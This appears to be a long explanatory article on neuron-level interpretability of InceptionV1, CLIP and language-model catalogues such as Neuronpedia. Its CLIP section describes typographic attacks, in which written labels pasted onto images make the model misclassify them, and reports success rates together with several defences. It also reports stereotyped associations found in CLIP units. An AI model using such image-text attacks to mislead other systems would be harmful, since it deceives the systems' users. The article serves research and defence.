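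Neuronpedia has far more entries but no pages for InceptionV1 or CLIP. It began as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 Small, an early language model, using data and code from OpenAI's Superalignment team. Lin (2025) recalls in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* that visitors could at first play a game in which they wrote explanations of neurons. They contributed more than 10,000 explanations, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's. Lin closed the game in early 2024 because it served only one research question.

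Neuronpedia then turned to serving researchers more broadly, and much of its catalogue now consists of features found by sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a layer's activations in terms of a larger set of directions. More recently, it has returned to cataloguing neurons. On 9 November 2026, it announced on its blog, *The Residual Stream*, pages for 8.6 million neurons in nine models, along with 1.3 million explanations from the community.

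On a Neuronpedia page, a visitor can type in a sentence and see whether the unit responds, which is a quick way to test a theory based on the top examples. A separate tool lets visitors change activations and see how the model's output changes. For a language model, this is close to the experiment that the car example needed and Microscope couldn't offer.

Neuronpedia is also better protected against disappearing. In March 2025, Lin released its code and more than four terabytes of data, so anyone can run a copy. Every page has its own link, as in Microscope. If the main site closed, those links would break, but the entries would survive as long as someone kept the data. Neuronpedia still depends on people being willing to host it and on funders that include Open Philanthropy and Anthropic.

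The interpretability company Goodfire opened another catalogue, which it calls a neuron atlas, a day after Neuronpedia's announcement. It accompanies work on the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. Despite its name, the catalogue is more like Microscope than like the Activation Atlas, because the researchers treat single neurons as the basic units and argue that they can be understood individually. They used AI agents to run experiments on neurons and describe them in words, which Microscope left to its visitors.

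## What did going through InceptionV1's units reveal?

Chris Olah set out to spend at least a little time thinking about every unit in InceptionV1. In 2020, he and his colleagues at OpenAI published a survey of the 1,056 units in the first five layers. The survey sorts them into families of units that detect variations of the same thing, such as one kind of edge at different angles. Two families, high-low frequency detectors and curve detectors, later had their own articles, and the evidence for them goes well beyond what a Microscope page could show.

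### The families of the first five layers

| Layer | Units | Some of the families |
|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 64 | Gabor filters and colour contrasts, together about 85% of the layer |
| conv2d1 | 64 | Complex Gabor filters, more flexible colour contrasts |
| conv2d2 | 192 | Lines (about 25%), tiny curves, corners |
| 3a | 256 | High-low frequency detectors (15 units, or 6%), black-and-white detectors, small circles, triangles |
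| 3b | 480 | Curves (10 units, or 2%), object boundaries, partings in fur, very small heads |

Gabor filters respond to stripes or edges at one angle. Researchers had long known that the first layer of a vision network consists mostly of Gabor filters and colour-contrast units, but they knew much less about the later layers. The 85% figure comes from a summary of the *Distill* survey in the newsletter Dynamically Typed.

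The survey also traces how some families develop from earlier ones. A Gabor filter responds to an edge only if a particular side is dark, but most of these filters have a partner with the opposite weights. Suppose one filter has an activation of 3 for an edge that is dark on the left and zero for its mirror image, and its partner does the reverse. A unit in the next layer with a weight of 1 on each, called a complex Gabor filter, receives 3 in both cases, so it detects the edge whichever side is dark. The black-and-white detectors in 3a develop from colour detectors. Almost all their large weights are negative and come from those detectors, so any colour suppresses them.

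Olah's team warned that people had defined these families ad hoc. They suspected that some were real, but described many others as categories of convenience or ones they had little confidence in. The team had studied some units for months but many for only a few minutes. The name "triangle detectors" can mislead, because later layers often seem to use these units just to detect several edges at once. Many units in 3b fit no family well, including some that seem to be on the way to detecting parts of animals but still respond to much else. The shares in the table therefore depend partly on how the team grouped the units.

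Sorting units by hand can identify features that automatic labelling misses. Network Dissection, an earlier automatic method, compares each unit with a fixed list of concepts that people have marked in photographs. Its best match for unit 3b:372 was a cat. Olah's team looked at the unit and concluded that it detects whiskers pointing to the left, a concept missing from the list.

### High-low frequency detectors

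Spatial frequency measures how finely a pattern varies. Feathers in sharp focus have a high spatial frequency, and a blurred background has a low one. Fifteen units in 3a respond where a high-frequency pattern on one side meets a low-frequency pattern on the other.

Schubert, Voss and colleagues (2021), in *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, write that they would not have expected such units. They found the units while working systematically through the early layers, and Olah first picked them out as worth studying. One odd picture would have been easy to overlook, but fifteen with the same contrast at different angles suggested a pattern. OpenAI credited quick browsing for this discovery.

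The photographs that excite these units include a hummingbird's head feathers and the latticework of a microphone, both against blurred backgrounds, as well as an MP3 player with a brushed metal finish next to a shiny screen, and the text of a watermark. The units detect a change in frequency rather than object boundaries as such, since a watermark's edge isn't the edge of an object. To test this, the team drew artificial patterns and varied their angle and the ratio between the two frequencies. Each unit responded to a limited range of angles, and together the units covered the full circle.

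The weights mostly support the explanation that earlier units detect fine and coarse textures in general, and 3a gives each high-low frequency detector its direction through the placement of its weights. The alternative is that earlier units already respond to frequency changes in particular directions. The strongest inputs to all the detectors come from the same two groups of units in conv2d2, one for fine textures and one for coarse textures.

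Suppose, with invented numbers, that a detector gives fine texture a weight of 1 on the left and −1 on the right, and coarse texture the reverse. Feathers on the left produce a fine-texture activation of 3, and a blurred background on the right produces a coarse-texture activation of 2. The sum is 3 + 2 = 5, so the detector responds. In the mirror image, the sum is −3 − 2 = −5, so the detector outputs zero. If feathers fill the whole window, the sum is 3 − 3 = 0.

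To check that the two groups were real, Schubert and colleagues factorized the weights, much as the Building Blocks interfaces factorize activations. This produced one combination of units for high frequencies and one for low frequencies. On artificial textures, the combinations responded to frequency as predicted and were mostly unaffected by angle. InceptionV1 condenses units into mixtures at this step, as it does between 4b and 4c, which might have made the split look neater. But the team found similar combinations in networks that don't condense units this way. A few inputs fit the account less well. Unit 181 in conv2d2, for instance, already detects contrasts between textures, although the detector that the team examined seems to use it simply as evidence of high frequency.

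The next layer uses high-low frequency detectors mainly to find where objects end. Of the 20 units in 3b with the strongest connections to these detectors, eight help to detect boundaries. Unit 3b:345 detects vertical boundaries and responds to a change in frequency in either direction. It also uses edges, colour contrasts and the ends of lines. Some units have negative weights from high-low frequency detectors, which helps them detect regions that continue without a break.

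### Similar cells in the mouse

In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues wrote that if artificial networks could predict a feature that biologists then found in animals, this would be extremely strong evidence that different visual systems learn the same features. Some neuroscientists had told them that high-low frequency detectors might be a candidate. Six years later, *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (Ding, Tran and colleagues, 2026) described cells with a similar preference in the first area of the mouse cortex that processes vision.

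Their method was a form of feature visualization for living cells. They showed mice 5,100 ImageNet photographs, recorded the responses of thousands of cells, and trained a convolutional network to predict them. They then used the network to generate 20 images for each cell that differed from one another as much as possible, but were each predicted to produce at least 85% of the response to the cell's best image. When they showed these images to the same mice, the cells responded on average 75% as strongly as they did to their best image, which is reasonably close to the prediction.

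For many cells, one part of the images always contained the same pattern, while the other part could contain any piece of a particular texture. In 77% of a random sample of 1,200 cells, the texture had a higher spatial frequency than the fixed pattern. The researchers also took outlines of birds from photographs and filled each bird and its background with different stripes. Almost every cell responded most strongly to a piece of an image that contained a boundary. For 39% of the cells, the stripes on the two sides of that boundary differed only in frequency, and for 22% only in angle.

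Ding and colleagues write that this closely parallels the high-low frequency detectors in artificial networks. The parallel isn't exact, because the mouse cells require a specific pattern in the low-frequency part, while InceptionV1 builds its detectors from units that respond to low frequencies in general. The experiment with striped birds relied on the network's predictions, without recordings from the mice. The abstract of an earlier version, *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex* (2025), suggested that universal visual representations govern both biological and artificial systems. The published abstract leaves this out, and the discussion says only that the feature may be common to both. The two lines of research weren't entirely separate, since Sophia Sanborn, a co-author of the mouse study, had discussed links to neuroscience with Olah's team before *Zoom In* appeared.

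### Curve detectors

Curve detectors were less surprising, since neuroscientists already believed that animals have them. The OpenAI team chose to study them partly because many researchers doubted that units beyond the first layer detect anything meaningful, and curves seemed the easiest case for showing that they do. Curves are easy to draw and only a small step from edges, which everyone agreed that units detect.

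The ten curve detectors in 3b respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at a different angle. A feature visualization and a row of photographs suggest this at a glance. *Curve Detectors* and its sequel tested this in several other ways.

Nick Cammarata took more than 800 photographs that activated unit 3b:379 to different degrees. Without seeing the activations, he sorted them into curves at the unit's preferred angle, imperfect curves, curves at the wrong angle, and images without a curve. His labels matched the activations well. Clear curves produced the strongest responses, and flat or tilted curves produced weaker ones. The lowest values, measured before the network replaces negative values with zero, came from curves more than 45 degrees away from the preferred angle.

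However, most of the unit's responses are weak and come from less obvious images. When responses are weighted by strength, clear and imperfect curves account for 55% of the unit's output. The team attributed much of the rest to labelling errors. Cammarata had begun to see afterimages of curves and found subtle ones hard to judge, and pictures of what had activated the unit showed curves in many images he had labelled as having none. This explanation is plausible, but the pictures aren't an independent check, because the program built them from the units in 3a that feed into 3b:379, and many of those detect lines and curves themselves.

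The team next drew curves and varied their angle and radius. Some of these drawings raised a unit's activation up to 24 standard deviations above its average, far more than photographs usually do. Colour and brightness made little difference. The team also drew corners to test whether the units responded to any shape in the right orientation. A corner produced some response when one of its sides lined up with a unit's preferred curve, and rounding the corner strengthened the response.

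These drawings also showed that barely visible changes in angle or radius could move a unit's activation by several standard deviations, which photographs would hardly have revealed. The units are therefore less stable than they look in their clean pictures.

As the team rotated a photograph that activated one detector, that detector's response weakened and the detector for the next angle responded instead. This supports the idea that the ten units detect one shape at different angles rather than ten similar shapes.

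A curve detector in 3b takes much of its input from simpler curve detectors in 3a. The positive weights from a 3a detector at a similar angle lie along a curve, so the 3b unit adds up evidence for short pieces of curve at each point along it. Detectors for the opposite angle have negative weights in the same places. This pattern rotates with the 3b unit's preferred angle. Unlike the 3b detectors, those in 3a also respond weakly to curves that face the opposite way. Olah and colleagues say they don't understand the role of many other small weights.

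In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) used this account to set the weights of a new network by hand, without any training. Its curve detectors responded much like InceptionV1's to artificial curves across a range of radii and angles, so the team understood enough of the mechanism to reproduce its main behaviour. But the comparison used drawn curves, so the small, unexplained weights could still matter for photographs.

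The team expected to spend a week on the ten curve detectors but spent months. They reported that they had understood the basics at first glance, so the quick reading of the pictures was right for these units, but curve detectors are among the easiest units to read. Unit 4a:406, one layer later, looks like a detector for upward-facing curves that also responds, confusingly, at two other angles. The photographs show that it detects the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle.

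### Which findings needed every unit?

A researcher with access to only one high-low frequency detector could have worked out what it responds to and which earlier units feed into it. The same is true of the black-and-white detectors and the whisker detector, and most of the tests on 3b:379 could also have been done with access to that unit alone. Browsing helped researchers find these units, but the explanations don't depend on the rest of the catalogue.

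Checking whether a family of detectors covers every angle requires looking at more than one unit. When the team plotted the responses of all ten curve detectors in 3b around a circle, they found two large gaps near the top and smaller ones at the bottom. The gaps are partly explained by a separate family of double curve detectors, which each respond at two angles and help to fill them. Someone who studied only the ten curve detectors might conclude that the network barely detected certain curves.

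The full set also shows that many units are near-duplicates. Olah's team often found a dozen that detect the same feature at different angles or in different colours. This matters for experiments that remove a unit, because the similar units that remain may still detect much of what it detected. It also makes the connections between units simpler to study. Fifteen high-low frequency detectors, for example, all use the same two groups of inputs, so one explanation covers nearly everything about their connections.

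The modules of InceptionV1 run several branches side by side, and related units also tend to gather in the same branch, a pattern that can't be seen by looking at one unit. In module 4a, for example, the branch with five by five windows seems to specialize in three-dimensional shapes. AlexNet's first layer is split into two branches, one with black-and-white Gabor filters and the other with low-frequency colour detectors. *Branch Specialization* reports that this grouping also happens in later layers and in a wide range of models.

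### Do the same features recur in other models?

If different networks learn the same features, a catalogue of InceptionV1 is also a partial guide to networks that nobody has catalogued. Olah and colleagues imagined a periodic table of visual features. If networks don't share features, researchers would have to start again with each new model, and it might be better to focus on a few important models.

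"Zoom In" calls its own evidence that different networks learn the same features "anecdotal". It shows curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors from AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50 side by side. The researchers had also seen a couple of low-level features recur in models trained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet. But units with similar pictures could work by different mechanisms. A statistical match between two units isn't conclusive either, because a detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies would respond to many of the same photographs. In the researchers' view, a proper test would involve finding matching features over several layers of many models and showing that the weights between them match too.

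Schubert and colleagues came closer to this for high-low frequency detectors. They found individual units that resembled InceptionV1's in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50. All of them were about 30% of the way through their network, although the networks differ greatly in design. The team then factorized the weights in AlexNet, ResNetV2-50 and another relative of InceptionV1, and each time found one input for high frequencies and one for low frequencies, which suggests that the units also work in the same way. They also found a few candidates in the version of AlexNet trained on Places. Readers could look for such counterparts in Microscope, which had both AlexNets and a ResNet v2. This is good evidence, but it covers only one family of units in an early layer of convolutional classifiers.

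The team planned a similar comparison for curve detectors as the last of three articles, but only the first two appeared in the series. *Curve Detectors* does mention that the units also respond slightly to short lines at right angles to the curve, like the teeth of a comb. The team had several theories about the reason but favoured none. Curve detectors in many models respond this way, including models trained on images of places. There is also a weak hint of it in a macaque, where one of the images that most excited a brain cell was a circle with lines sticking out.

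Later researchers looked for matches automatically. *Rosetta Neurons* (2023), by Dravid and colleagues, compares eight kinds of model, including classifiers, a version of CLIP, models trained without labels, and models that generate images. None of them is InceptionV1. The method works as follows:

1. An image generator produces 1,600 images, and the other models process them.
2. For each pair of units, one from the generator and one from another model, the program calculates the correlation between their activations over all images and positions. A high correlation means that the two units respond in the same places.
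3. It keeps a pair only if each unit is among the other's five closest matches. This removes one-sided matches, such as a vague "animal" unit that resembles many specific ones.
4. It keeps the generator's units that have a partner in every other model, and groups near-duplicates together.

About 50 shared concepts typically remained. For images of the tench, a fish that people often hold up in photographs, these concepts included the fish and the person's head, hand and shirt, as well as contours, shading and skin tone. So some shared features are much more complex than curves, and they occur in models trained very differently.

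Fifty is few compared with the thousands of units in these models, but a unit counts only if it has a partner in every model, which excludes many features that only some of the models share. However, correlation can still confuse features that occur together, especially when all the images show the same kind of object. Dravid and colleagues reduced this problem by generating several new images that matched the activations of a single shared unit. One unit that might have seemed to detect hats turned out to respond to the colour red.

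They also tested whether the matches carry useful information from one model to another. They tried to recreate 5,000 ImageNet photographs with an image generator, first by comparing the results with the originals and then by also requiring the matched units to agree. Adding this requirement raised a standard measure of pixel accuracy from 13.99 to 15.42 decibels, a modest gain that chance correlations would be unlikely to produce.

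*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) applies the idea to larger models. It pairs units of DiT, an image generator, with units of OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, at four model sizes. For each pair, it shows photographs that excite both units. The examples were selected, so they show that matches exist at every size but not how common they are.

Searching for matches also reveals little about what the models don't share. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) looked for differences, using features that sparse autoencoders had found in CLIP and DINOv2. The photographs that activated these features most strongly were enough to reveal fundamental differences between the models, and CLIP in particular had reliable features for cultural subjects. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* also found concepts that appeared almost only in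 DINOv2. Both studies compared combinations of units rather than single units, but they suggest that what a model learns beyond the basics depends on its training.

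## What did going through CLIP's units reveal?

InceptionV1 learned from photographs that each had one of 1,000 labels, while CLIP learned from images and their captions, which mention far more than the objects in view. The caption of a stadium photograph, for example, may name the sport, the city and a player. Goh and colleagues examined CLIP's units and found ones for celebrities, countries, moods and holidays. Many respond to written words as well as to pictures.

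### How CLIP learns from captions

CLIP has two halves. In the versions that the team studied, the vision half is a convolutional network that turns an image into a vector. The language half is a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and it turns a text into another vector. CLIP compares the two by the angle between them:

similarity = (image vector · text vector) / (|image vector| |text vector|)

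Training raises the similarity CLIP computes between an image and its own caption and lowers it for mismatched pairs. OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million captioned images from the internet, and it learned to predict which of 32,768 texts belonged to an image (Kahn, 2021, *Researchers are peering inside computer brains. What they've found will surprise you*).

After training, CLIP can sort images into any classes a user can describe. The user writes a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a piggy bank", and CLIP picks the class whose phrase best matches the image. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled examples.

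OpenAI trained CLIP models of several sizes. Goh and colleagues had trouble getting feature visualization to work on the largest ones, for reasons they did not understand, and concentrated on the mid-sized RN50x4. Most of their findings concern the last convolutional layer of its vision half, which has 2,560 units.

### One unit for photographs, drawings and words

Michael Petrov and Gabriel Goh discovered the first of these units while looking through dataset examples. Unit 244 responds to photographs of spiders and of people dressed as Spider-Man, to comics and drawings of the character, and to the written word "spider". The team calls such units multimodal, meaning they respond to the same subject in a photograph, a drawing and an image of its name. The word is part of the image, so the vision half has to recognize it from pixels. InceptionV1's unit 483 detects people, but it responds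 only to photographs of faces and hardly at all to drawings or text.

The team took the term from neuroscience. In 2005, Quiroga and colleagues described a cell in a human brain that responded to photographs and sketches of the actress Halle Berry and to her written name. CLIP's units behave similarly, but they also respond, more weakly, to related subjects. A Barack Obama unit responds to Michelle Obama, and a morning unit responds to pictures of breakfast. Goh and colleagues therefore think of the units as something like topics, not as detectors for one person or thing.

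### The team's tools

Ordinary feature visualization works badly for a unit that responds to several kinds of image. It tends to draw them all at once, which makes no sense to a viewer, or to draw only one. Goh developed faceted feature visualization, which makes a separate picture for each theme, such as faces, text, logos or architecture. The program first trains a simple classifier to tell images of the theme from ordinary images, using the activations in an earlier layer. It then optimizes an image for this score:

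score = f(g(x)) + wᵀ(g(x) ⊙ ∇f(g(x)))

g(x) is the earlier layer's activations for image x, f(g(x)) is the unit's activation, and w holds the weights of the simple classifier. ⊙ means multiplying matching entries, so the part in brackets is activation times gradient, the attribution formula from Building Blocks. The second term therefore rewards activations that both belong to the theme and excite the unit. Without the gradient, the term would reward any face, and the team found that the pictures were much worse.

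The program steers the image towards a face, so the presence of a face is weak evidence of what the unit detects. The expression is more informative, and for units related to emotions, the faces are smiling, crying or wide-eyed with shock.

Text feature visualization looks for a caption, instead of an image, that matches a unit. The program changes a text bit by bit and keeps the changes that improve the match. For a unit the team labelled "shocked", one result was "omg! ftheshockedcofphie". The published examples are the best from a set of 28. The team also turned English words into images and recorded which images activated each unit most. Goh built a search that lets a researcher start from a phrase and find the relevant units.

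Nick Cammarata labelled more than 1,500 images by hand, as he had done for the curve detector 3b:379. About 650 were for a Donald Trump unit and covered its whole range of activations. More than 90% of the images that drove the unit above 30 standard deviations were related to Trump.

### The families

| Family | Example | What excites the unit |
|---|---|---|
| People | Jesus Christ | Crosses, crowns of thorns, paintings of him, his written name |
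| Regions | Australia | Place names, and the region's location on an unlabelled world map |
| Emotions | Happiness | Smiles, words such as "joy" |
| Colours | Yellow | The colour, and the words "yellow", "banana" and "lemon" |
| Holidays | – | The name of a holiday, its decorations and other trappings |
| Art styles | Units 75, 122 and 587 | Particular ways of drawing, rendering or photographing |
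| Counting | Units 17, 202 and 310 | A certain number of copies of the same person or thing |
| Typography | "-ing" | Strings of letters close to "-ing", in various sizes and rotations |

There are also families for religions, brands, fictional universes and periods of time. OpenAI described most units in RN50x4 as readily interpretable, based on a sample of 50. The team judged 76% of the sample to be interpretable and 18% to be polysemantic but with parts that made sense. They couldn't interpret the remaining 6%.

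The team also estimated how many units are regional. For 64 units, or 2.5% of the layer, the five words that excited the unit most were all geographic. This count misses a Canada unit that responds to "hockey", so the team put the true share at about 4%, or as much as 8% under a looser definition, which is roughly 100 to 200 units. Three of the units respond to different parts of Africa.

CLIP models differ in which subjects have their own unit. Donald Trump was the only person with a unit in every CLIP model the team examined. Every model had an Australia unit, but some had none for the United Kingdom and seemed to include it in a Europe unit. Labels from RN50x4 therefore don't reliably show which units another CLIP model has.

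### How units combine in a classification

To see how a text makes use of the units, Goh and colleagues simplified the last step of CLIP by ignoring the positions in the image:

logit = x_imgᵀ W x_text / (|x_img| |x_text|)

Here x_img is the list of unit activations, x_text is the text's vector, and W is a fixed table of weights. For a given text, W x_text gives one weight per unit, so an emotion word can be read as a weighted sum of units. "Surprised" comes out as celebration plus shock, "bored" as relaxed plus grumpy, and "intimate" as a soft smile plus a heart minus sickness. To check this simplification, the team artificially raised the activation of each word's most important unit on a blank image, and the word's logit rose as expected. This confirms the most important unit in each sum, but the team had also removed some units from the sums by hand.

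Something similar works for ImageNet classes. The team trained a classifier that used an average of only three units per class. Its top five guesses included the correct class 56.4% of the time, which is poor by modern standards but remarkable for so few units.

In OpenAI's example of what can go wrong, the class "piggy bank" depends on a finance unit, number 1330, which responds to piggy banks but also to a row of dollar signs. Suppose, with invented weights, that the "piggy bank" logit is 2 × finance + 1 × toys and the "poodle" logit is 2 × dog. A photograph of a poodle gives the dog unit an activation of 3 and the other two zero, so "poodle" wins by 6 to 0. Dollar signs drawn over the dog raise the finance unit to 4 and leave the dog unit at 3, so "piggy bank" now wins by 8 to 6.

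### Typographic attacks

Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, had noticed that it was learning to read. When the team found that CLIP used text to classify images, he suggested attacking it with text. In the best-known example, CLIP classifies an apple with a paper label reading "iPod" as an iPod with near certainty. The team called this a typographic attack. It needs only pen and paper, whereas the copy-and-paste patches from the atlas required a picture of something else.

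To measure how often such attacks work, the researchers printed a short text at the same eight places on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They counted an attack as successful if the intended class came out on top and had not done so before. A classifier trained on CLIP's activations gave these results:

| Text | Intended class | Pixels changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| trash | Waste container | 7.59% | 95.4% |
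| shark | Great white shark | 8.33% | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 8.44% | 46.5% |
| Three dollar signs | Piggy bank | 6.99% | 36.4% |

The most successful attacks reached 97%. The team found "trash", "meow" and the dollar signs by looking for units that respond to particular text. They found "shark", "pizza", "iPod" and several others by trying the names of ImageNet classes, which doesn't require a catalogue. Browsing added attacks that don't name the target. The team did not report switching off the finance unit to see whether the dollar signs stopped working, so the explanation remains likely but untested.

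Rohin Shah objected in the Alignment Newsletter to saying that CLIP "thinks" the apple is an iPod, because the image does contain the word "iPod" and CLIP has to choose a single class, with no option for an apple with a label on it. He later reported that better-worded phrases make the attacks much less effective. This is a fair point about zero-shot classification, but the classifier in the table didn't use phrases, so their wording can't explain the attack success rates there. That classifier did still have to choose a single class, so that part of his objection applies to it too.

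Stanislav Fort's *Pixels still beat text* tested how strong the effect is. Fort wrote class names by hand and pasted them onto images from CIFAR-10, a ten-class test. When the names were correct, CLIP's accuracy rose from 87.37% to 100%. Tiny changes to the pixels could still make CLIP answer incorrectly, and adding another sticker with the correct name then restored the right answer.

The weakness has persisted in newer models. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of attacks on household robots, cites a benchmark called SCAM, on which 99 vision-language models lost an average of 26% of their accuracy.

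### Where CLIP reads text

Later research has mostly studied versions of CLIP whose vision half is also a transformer. In these versions, components called attention heads gather information from the image's patches into an extra vector, the class token. Each head gives every patch a weight and adds a weighted mixture of the patches' contents to the class token.

In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for the attention heads that respond to text in images. They added text to the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured how much of each head's attention fell there. A few heads, all in the second half of the network, put an unusually large share of their attention on that area. The team then trained simple classifiers on the class token at every layer, using photographs with a misleading word on them. Information about the object built up gradually across the layers, while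 information about the word appeared abruptly after the text-responsive heads. By the last layer, the classifiers could identify the word more than 99% of the time. The class token therefore carries information about both the object and the word, which supports Shah's caution.

To test whether these heads cause the errors, Hufe and colleagues stopped them from writing to the class token, switching off at most about a tenth of a model's heads. Accuracy on photographs of objects with real labels attached rose by between 9 and 31 percentage points, depending on the model and the test. Accuracy on ordinary photographs usually fell by less than one point. In a CLIP model for diagnosing skin lesions, misleading text lowered accuracy by up to 22%, and switching off the heads recovered most of the loss.

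In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) found the reading heads without labelled images. They trained a relative of the sparse autoencoder to learn a separate set of features for each head. For each feature, they collected the images that activate it most and measured how similar those images are. The images for an object feature are alike, while those for a text feature have nothing in common except some writing, so a person browsing them might easily mistake the text feature for a polysemantic one.

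Their comparison includes Defense-Prefix, an earlier method that adds a learned token in front of the class name. The figures are percentages of correct answers, averaged over five models:

| Defence | Ordinary photographs | RTA-100 (attacked) | Disentangling (attacked) | PAINT (attacked) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5 | 55.1 | 45.6 | 55.1 |
| Defense-Prefix | 81.4 | 63.6 | 67.8 | 67.8 |
| Dyslexify | 81.3 | 66.1 | 63.7 | 70.9 |
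| Liu and colleagues, always on | 80.5 | 69.9 | 82.4 | 70.9 |
| Liu and colleagues, only when a head is unusually active | 81.4 | 67.7 | 76.8 | 68.4 |

The ranking isn't entirely settled. Dyslexify itself reported an average of 72.2% on PAINT with more data, better than either version of the newer method in the table. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) instead used sparse autoencoders trained on whole layers. Liu and colleagues reported that it performed about as well as Defense-Prefix.

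Hufe and colleagues acknowledge that protecting the class token may not be enough for larger systems that also use the patches. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) applied a related defence to the vision halves of several such systems, which then answered questions about attacked images substantially better. Lu, Yin and Huang's *QuISE* (2026) needs no access to the model. It finds text in the image that is likely to affect the answer, replaces it with two different irrelevant texts, and checks whether the model's answers agree. Across four models, its recovery rate was 67.9% to 75.0% and its harm rate was about 1% or less.

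These results refine the 2021 explanation by Goh and colleagues, who described units in which a picture and a word already have the same effect. The newer studies suggest that reading takes place in separate components, which can be switched off while object recognition stays largely intact. But they concern transformers, so they don't establish that RN50x4 has a similar division.

### Harmful associations

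Browsing also turned up stereotypes. According to OpenAI, a Middle East unit (1895) is associated with terrorism, and an immigration unit (395) responds to Latin America. Unit 1257 responds to both dark-skinned people and gorillas. OpenAI called such associations unacceptable and compared the one in unit 1257 to earlier photo-tagging incidents, which Kahn connects with Google.

A single unit could be unrepresentative, so Goh and colleagues also compared words across the whole layer. They turned each word into an image, recorded the activations, and subtracted the average for 10,000 English words. Without the subtraction, almost any two words produce similar activations because both are black text on white. After the subtraction, the word most similar to "Terrorist", apart from words containing "terror", was "Muslims", with a similarity of 0.52. The combinations of units that represented emotions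 had similar problems. "Pressured" drew on a unit for Asian culture, and "confident" drew on one for being overweight.

A biased association in CLIP doesn't always lead to a biased answer. The team notes that a unit for hateful content could help CLIP match a hateful image with a caption that refutes it. Some associations may also have no direct effect. Symbols of black and gay rights pushed the Trump unit about 3 to 6 standard deviations below zero, but the network replaces negative values with zero before passing them on. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told Kahn that fairly few extra training examples might correct such biases.

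### How well do the labels hold up?

The people who searched for the units also named them and judged how many were interpretable. The 76% figure has a margin of error of 12 points either way, which accounts for the random selection of 50 units but not for generous judgement. Cammarata labelled images without seeing the activations, which is a better safeguard, but the team reports this for only three units.

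One of the three shows how a page of top photographs can mislead. The team calls it an East Africa unit, although the country name it responds to most strongly is Ghana, which is in West Africa. Among more than 400 labelled images, flags, country names and other national symbols produced the strongest responses. Medium responses are far more common, and they came mostly from images of people of African descent. Someone who saw only the top images would probably miss that the unit usually responds to people's appearance.

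Labelling also can't establish that most images of Trump cause a high activation, only that most images with a high activation are of Trump. The team partly made up for this by measuring the unit's response to photographs of Trump and ten other people speaking at a microphone. The photographs of Trump had the highest activations.

Other units respond to several subjects, which sometimes seem linked by more than chance. One responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, and another to actors and velociraptors. Goh and colleagues call these units conjoined. They suspect that the subjects overlapped in one superficial way, such as spelling, and that the unit's response then spread to other kinds of image, but they can't rule out coincidence.

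Bu and Gandelsman (2025), in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, measured how much is lost by giving each unit a single meaning. They used RN50x16, a larger relative of RN50x4. In these models, the last layer's units reach the output through several attention heads, and a unit can contribute something different through each. When they reduced each unit's contribution to a single direction in the space that images and texts share, accuracy on ImageNet fell from 70.7% to 66.9%. When they did this for each pair of a unit and a head instead, accuracy stayed at 70.7%. Unit 624, for example, responds to butterflies, while its path through head 21 is most active for butterflies on clothing. One label per unit therefore captures most but not all of what the layer contributes, and even the pairs are often polysemantic.

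Some of what CLIP can recognize doesn't appear in the catalogue. CLIP can often identify photographs taken in San Francisco, and sometimes the neighbourhood, but OpenAI found no San Francisco unit and no simple combination of units such as "California" plus "city". Most of the people CLIP recognizes also have no unit of their own.

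## How far can the pictures on a unit's page be trusted?

People use the pictures on a unit's page to guess what the unit detects, and they expect the guess to hold for other images. In 2020, a group at the University of Tübingen began testing this, mostly with InceptionV1, by asking people to predict how units would respond to new images. The pictures helped, but less than many interpretability researchers had assumed.

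### Predicting what excites a unit

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, showed people two ImageNet photographs, one from among those that excite a particular unit most and one from among those that excite it least. Participants had to pick the one that excites the unit more, so guessing would be right half the time. For reference, they also saw nine pictures that strongly excite the unit and nine that do the opposite. These were either feature visualizations made with the 2017 method or other photographs.

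In the first experiment, ten people chose correctly 82% of the time with feature visualizations and 92% of the time with photographs. Without any pictures, they did little better than chance. They were also more confident with photographs, and 3.7 seconds faster on average. Feature visualizations therefore contain useful information about a unit, but photographs were more useful for this task. The researchers had included the photographs only as a simple baseline.

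A second experiment, with 23 people, varied the number of pictures. When people saw only one strongly exciting picture, they scored about 65% if it was a feature visualization and 73% if it was a photograph. This is a concern for catalogues, which often give a unit a single synthetic picture and no examples of what it doesn't respond to. People who knew convolutional networks well did no better than others. Units previously singled out as easy to interpret were not significantly easier than randomly chosen ones, so the published examples don't seem to have made the method look better than it is.

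Photographs had an advantage in this experiment because the questions were also about photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that an explanation is meant to show how a unit behaves on natural images. But the experiment didn't test whether feature visualizations show what causes a response.

### Predicting the effect of covering part of an image

If everything in an optimized image is there because it raised the activation, as *Zoom In* argues, the image should help a person work out which part of a photograph the unit responds to. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021). They made two copies of a photograph that strongly excites a unit and covered about a sixth of each copy with a plain square. They placed the square where it lowered the activation most in one copy and least in the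 other. Participants had to choose the copy that still excited the unit more.

The researchers tested units from nine layers of InceptionV1 and recruited 50 people online for each of five conditions. People who saw no other pictures of what excites the unit were right 60% of the time. Those who saw feature visualizations were right about 67% of the time. People did almost equally well, at 66% to 67%, when they saw photographs, a mixture of photographs and feature visualizations, or photographs with all but the most important patch blurred.

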